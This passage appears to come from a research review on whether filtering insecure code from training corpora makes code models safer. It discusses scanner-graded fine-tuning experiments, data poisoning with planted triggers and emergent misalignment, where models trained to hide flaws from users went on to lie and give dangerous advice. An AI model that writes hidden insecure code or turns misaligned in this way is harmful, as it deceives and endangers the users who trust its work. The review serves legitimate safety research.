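The computation needed per confirmed flaw also depends on how common flaws are. The agents that Pourleyli and colleagues tested used about 800,000 tokens per confirmed flaw, but most of those flaws came from deliberately dangerous programs. If the agents could confirm a flaw in only one of every thousand files in a corpus, they would use about 150 million tokens per confirmed flaw. TruffleHog's check takes so much less computation that it remains practical even when very few repositories contain a working secret.

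No published study appears to have tested an AI auditor on loose files from a training corpus and checked its answers against independent ground truth. Pourleyli and colleagues came closest because their agents worked on separate Python files, but the files came from security datasets and no human checked the results. In a better test, experts would judge a random sample of files from a corpus, consulting the original projects where possible, and the AI auditor would see only the loose files.

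Such a test could show whether language models work better than ordinary scanners when part of a project is missing. For example, if the definition of `clean` is missing, a model can guess from the name that the function makes a visitor's text safe. That guess will often be right in ordinary code, but an attacker could choose the name to mislead the auditor.

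## Training experiments that remove or add insecure code

Auditors look for insecure code in a corpus largely because they expect a model to copy it. Some researchers have tested this by fine-tuning one copy of a model on a full set of code and another on the same set without the parts that a scanner flagged. In the largest of these experiments, the model trained on the cleaned set wrote far fewer functions that the scanner flagged, but no published experiment appears to have used independent security tests to check whether removing flagged code makes a model's programs safer. Other researchers have added insecure code to the training data, and some of their models began to misbehave on questions unrelated to programming.

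### Fine-tuning on cleaned code

Improta and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder on their 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, each paired with a description. They then removed every function in which Semgrep had found a quality issue or a syntax error, and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. Each version of the model wrote functions for the same 551,641 descriptions, and Semgrep scanned the results. The row for security issues is calculated from the published totals and the share of each type.

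| | Original model | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on cleaned set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Functions with a quality issue | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with a syntax error | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Quality issues, total | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security issues | 5,150 | 5,030 | 2,760 |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the data cut the share of functions with a quality issue by almost two thirds. It made no clear difference to correctness on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests. The scores were 51% and 50%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. HumanEval's problems are mostly small exercises that don't involve databases or passwords, so it would probably not have shown whether removing flagged code made the model worse at tasks that do.

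Security issues fell by about 45%, less than the headline figure and less than the drops in maintainability issues (71%) and breaches of good practice (75%). The model fine-tuned on the cleaned set still produced about 2,760 security issues, even though Semgrep had flagged nothing in that set. The model presumably learned many of these patterns in its original training.

Improta and colleagues also report that the odds of a low-quality function were six times higher for the model trained on everything, although its rate of such functions was only 2.7 times as high (5.85% against 2.16%). The larger figure appears to come from a paired test, which counts only the descriptions for which exactly one of the two models wrote a low-quality function.

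Each fine-tuned model comes from a single training run, so the statistical tests account for variation between functions but not between runs. The difference is probably too large to result from variation between runs, so the experiment is good evidence that a model writes fewer of the patterns Semgrep detects if its fine-tuning data doesn't contain them.

### When one scanner cleans the data and grades the output

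It is weaker evidence that the model writes safer code, because the experiment used Semgrep both to select what to remove and to evaluate the result. If Semgrep has no rule for a type of flaw, that flaw stays in the training data and isn't counted in the model's output. The manual check of 400 issues doesn't fix this, because it didn't look for flaws that Semgrep had missed.

The total fall in insecure code could be much smaller than the fall in code that Semgrep flags. Suppose a model writes 100 insecure programs and Semgrep flags 54 of them, as its recall on the GPT-4o samples would suggest. If cleaning the training data removes 45% of the flagged programs and none of the others, about 76 insecure programs remain, a fall of 24%. If Semgrep's recall were only 5%, close to the scanners' results on SecEvalPlus, the fall would be about 2%.

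The real effect could also be larger. A careless programmer may make several mistakes in the same function, so removing the function for one flaw that Semgrep detects could also remove flaws it misses. No one has measured either possibility.

Some of the apparent gain may also come from changes to code that was never dangerous. For the vehicle's listing number, the model fine-tuned on the cleaned set used SHA-256, a newer hash algorithm, instead of MD5. Semgrep no longer flagged the function, but the change probably made it no safer.

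When Lunghi and colleagues used scanner warnings to guide models as they wrote code, the number of programs the scanner didn't flag rose much more reliably than the number of secure programs. They changed the prompt or the code during generation and didn't retrain the models, so the size of the gap may not carry over to filtered training data. Their method of checking would still apply, and researchers could use it by giving both of Improta and colleagues' models a benchmark with security tests and counting how many working programs fail the security tests.

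### A five-prompt test and a vendor's figure

Xia and Alalfi ran a much smaller version of the experiment. They fine-tuned one copy of CodeT5, an older code model, on all the Python functions they had scanned and another on only the ones that Bandit hadn't flagged. They tested both models on five tasks where a programmer could easily introduce a flaw, and checked the answers both by hand and with Bandit.

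| Task | All functions | Cleaned set |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a string | Unusable | Unusable |
| Look up a user in a database | Fixable, insecure | Fixable, secure |
| Run a shell command | Unusable | Unusable |
| Evaluate an expression | Unusable | Unusable |
| Load data from a file | Correct, secure | Correct, secure |

The only clear difference was in the database task. The first model pasted the user name into the SQL command, as `find_invoices` does. The second used question marks as placeholders, but it repeated the same condition so many times that the query wouldn't have worked without repair.

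A difference on one task can't show that cleaning helped. If cleaning had no effect and the models happened to differ on one task, the model trained on cleaned data would still do better half the time. Xia and Alalfi submitted each prompt three times, but the answers were identical, so the repeats added no information. The answers were also very poor. In the encryption task, both models repeated the same checks on their inputs more than 40 times and never encrypted anything. The researchers suggest that short training and removing documentation from the code may have contributed, and they acknowledge that the low correctness limits their conclusions.

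The most impressive figure comes from Sonar, which sells data cleaning. In *Announcing SonarSweep*, its chief executive, Shaukat, says that models fine-tuned on data processed by the company's service wrote code with up to 67% fewer vulnerabilities and up to 42% fewer bugs than models trained on the original data. Sonar tested models with 1.5 billion to hundreds of billions of parameters on 4,442 Java assignments and judged the code with its own analysis. The 67% reduction was the best result, and the announcement gives no average.

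A second Sonar post, Tyler's *A technical look at SonarSweep for GPT-OSS-20B*, gives more detail about one model and reports a smaller improvement. It describes fine-tuning an open OpenAI model on 70,000 Java examples that Sonar's service had repaired and filtered. Vulnerabilities fell by about 41%, from 0.41 to 0.24 per thousand lines, while the share of programming problems solved barely changed, from 71.5% to 72.4%.

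But Tyler compares the tuned model with the original one, not with a model tuned on the same examples before cleaning. Some of the 41% could therefore come from the extra training. In the DeepSeek-Coder experiment, even fine-tuning on uncleaned data reduced the share of functions with a quality issue from 7.09% to 5.85%. A rate per thousand lines can also fall if a model writes longer programs. And Sonar's own scanner graded the code, so this experiment has the same circularity as the other two.

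### Adding code that a scanner flags

If flagged code teaches a model to write flaws, adding more of it to the training data should make the model's output less secure. The evidence for this is mixed. Improta and colleagues cite an experiment by Cotroneo and others in which vulnerable output rose more than proportionally as the researchers added vulnerable training code. The experiment used fewer than 700 functions, in training sets built for the purpose.

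*Poison with Style* (2026), a paper mainly about planted triggers, reports a different result for code from real projects. The researchers collected files from The Stack in which CodeQL had found flaws, removed the vulnerable functions, and trained models to write them back in. The training did not significantly increase insecure output for several dangerous types of flaw, including command injection (CWE-78), cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and SQL injection (CWE-89). The researchers note that the files did many different things, so the models might have needed far more examples.

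Another explanation may be that some of CodeQL's flags were wrong, or that the original models already wrote these flaws so often that more examples made little difference. Either way, the number of flagged files doesn't directly predict how much insecure code a model will write.

### Insecure code and wider misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a Python task and the assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others.

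Betley and colleagues compared this model with two others. One was trained on secure answers to the same requests, and the other on the same insecure answers, but with the user asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither of these two models showed the broad misbehaviour. The researchers' explanation is that an assistant appears malicious when it hides a flaw from an unsuspecting user, but not when it provides an example for a class.

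A scanner that reads only code can't tell the two datasets apart, because their insecure answers are identical and it will report the same flags for both. Yet the models trained on them answered ordinary questions very differently, so an auditor has to read the requests as well.

Files in a code corpus usually have no request attached, but a README or a comment can give similar context. A vulnerable login page might come from a real shop or from a course whose README says that every program in the repository is deliberately broken. Nobody appears to have tested whether such text changes what a model learns, as the teaching request did. If it does, an auditor who removes comments before scanning, as Xia and Alalfi did, may lose useful evidence.

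Scanners may also miss some of the flaws themselves. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) prints an example of this kind of training data, in which a program should fetch alerts only from a company's own servers. It checks each address against this pattern:

```python
allowed_urls = re.compile(r"https://[\w-]+.mycompany.com")
```

The programmer presumably meant the dot before `mycompany` literally, but in a pattern it matches any character. An attacker could register `evil-mycompany.com`, and the program would accept it. The flaw is much like the one in the redirect check that GPT-4o wrote, which neither Semgrep nor CodeQL flagged.

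In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the insecure examples by their effect on the model. For each of the 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 matched secure ones, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training on that example would change the model's parameters. They then measured how closely it matched the gradients of harmful answers from models that were already misaligned.

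Reddy and colleagues measured how often a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 60.4% with a Qwen model, only slightly better than chance, and 86.5% with a Mistral model. The harmful answers don't have to come from a misaligned model. The researchers also compared a general fine-tuning dataset, Tulu 3, with an existing collection of unsafe answers and removed the 20% of examples that matched most closely. Training on the rest cut the success rate of an attack on the models' safety training by up to 22%. That test didn't measure whether the models wrote safer code. Most of the researchers work for DatologyAI, a data-curation company.

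A gradient depends on the request as well as the code, so this approach could in principle separate the teaching examples from the others. It is also fairly fast. Reddy and colleagues processed a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. At that speed, 583 million files of similar length would take about 26 days.

### How much insecure code it takes

Every example in the original insecure dataset contained insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues tested smaller shares of insecure code by mixing the examples with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

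The results changed when the researchers asked the same questions but told the models to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the training data. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. With 90%, the rates were 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1. Raising the share from 20% to 90% made little difference to GPT-4o's average, although rates for individual questions varied and some fell. Some misbehaviour remained even with 5% insecure code.

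Fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful conversations reduced but didn't eliminate misalignment in GPT-4o models that had previously been fine-tuned only on insecure code. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of their answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

The teaching examples were also less harmless than they first appeared. GPT-4.1 models trained on them behaved normally on standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question was worded like a request for class materials. Models trained on secure code did not give misaligned answers to questions worded this way. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the effect varies between models.

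In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) mixed incorrect code with correct code rather than with conversation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, with 10% to 90% of them correct. Every share of correct code they tested was enough to keep the model's answers to moral questions almost unchanged. This agrees with the results on standard questions in *Conditional misalignment*, but Ouyang and colleagues don't report testing prompts that resemble the training data, where misalignment would be most likely to appear.

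Their paper should also carry less weight because it contradicts itself. It reports in one passage that 10% to 25% incorrect data had insignificant effects on performance and moral alignment, and in another that dangerous and misaligned answers rose by an order of magnitude. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a company that supplies training data.

None of these experiments establishes what share of insecure code is safe in a corpus. In the mixtures with conversation, all the code was insecure and all the clean data was chat, so a model could easily associate code with bad behaviour. In a real corpus, most of the clean data is also code. Dubiński and colleagues tested data of a single kind, using recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to three questions about the sea 1.4% to 8.7%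 of the time, and never to the matching ordinary questions. But fish perfectly predicted poison in those recipes, whereas no single feature predicts which files in a real corpus are insecure.

### Fine-tuning and pretraining

All these experiments fine-tuned models that had already gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from its main corpus. No published study appears to have pretrained a code model with and without security filtering and compared the results. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes pretraining data as the root of the problem and recommends filtering it. That is plausible, but the insecure output of finished models doesn't show how much filtering would help.

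With functions limited to 1,024 tokens each, the fine-tuning data in the DeepSeek-Coder experiment contained at most about 4.5 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the 2 trillion the model had already trained on. Filtering the pretraining corpus might work better, since the model would have no earlier source of the flagged patterns. It might also work worse, because fine-tuning comes last and can change a model's behavior with relatively little data.

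O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining data in their biology experiment, and the resulting model knew less about the dangerous topics. It is harder to remove a model's ability to write insecure code this way, because the model can write such code without ever having seen an insecure example. It can write `find_invoices` if it knows how to join strings and call a database, both of which it can learn from harmless code, and it only has to leave something out to write `delete_invoice`.

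A small experiment would take little compute. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 0.2% of what BigCode used for its largest StarCoder2 model. Researchers could train one model on a full corpus, one on a filtered corpus, and one on a corpus with the same number of files removed at random. They would need to compare the models with security tests, since using a scanner would make the experiment circular again.

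### Removing insecure code or labelling it

A developer could also keep insecure code and label it. The main argument for this is that people also want models to review code, and a model that has seen few flaws may be worse at recognising them. This is reasonable, but the filtering experiments didn't test whether removing flagged code makes a model a worse reviewer, because they measured only the code that models wrote.

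Labels can also help a model write safer code. Sun and colleagues' method, for example, needs both vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) added only 465 security examples, covering 23 types of flaw, to ordinary fine-tuning. CodeQL rated the resulting code as significantly more secure than code from models fine-tuned without them. However, the test scenarios targeted the same types of flaw, so the result doesn't show that the benefit extends to others.

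The teaching experiment supports labelling too, because a request that explained the insecure code largely prevented misbehaviour on ordinary questions. But a label can become a cue for bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", a method meant to stop models from treating the bad behaviour as normal. The models later gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions, including one to be as truth-seeking as possible. It may be safer to show the model insecure code and ask it to find the flaw, so it never practises writing one, but the experiments described here didn't test this.

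Accurate labels are scarce. *From Evaluation to Optimisation* (2026) lists two sets of Python functions that people labelled by type of flaw, one with 121 samples and the other with 342. Larger sets exist, but they mostly take their labels from scanners, which the paper describes as too unreliable. If a scanner wrongly flags a file, labelling the file does less damage than deleting it, since the file stays in the corpus. But if the scanner misses a flaw, labelling may do more damage than deletion. If the developer labels every file that Semgrep flags, the model could learn that unlabelled code is secure, and about 30% of the GPT-4o samples that Semgrep passed were insecure.

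File histories could supply better labels. An expert could compare each of the 19,944 CVE-linked files in the cleaned version of The Stack v2 with its later version and decide whether the earlier one was really vulnerable. At five minutes per file, this would take one person about 1,660 hours, or a little less than a working year. It would produce many more human-checked labels than either of the two Python sets contains, but only for flaws that somebody had already found and fixed.
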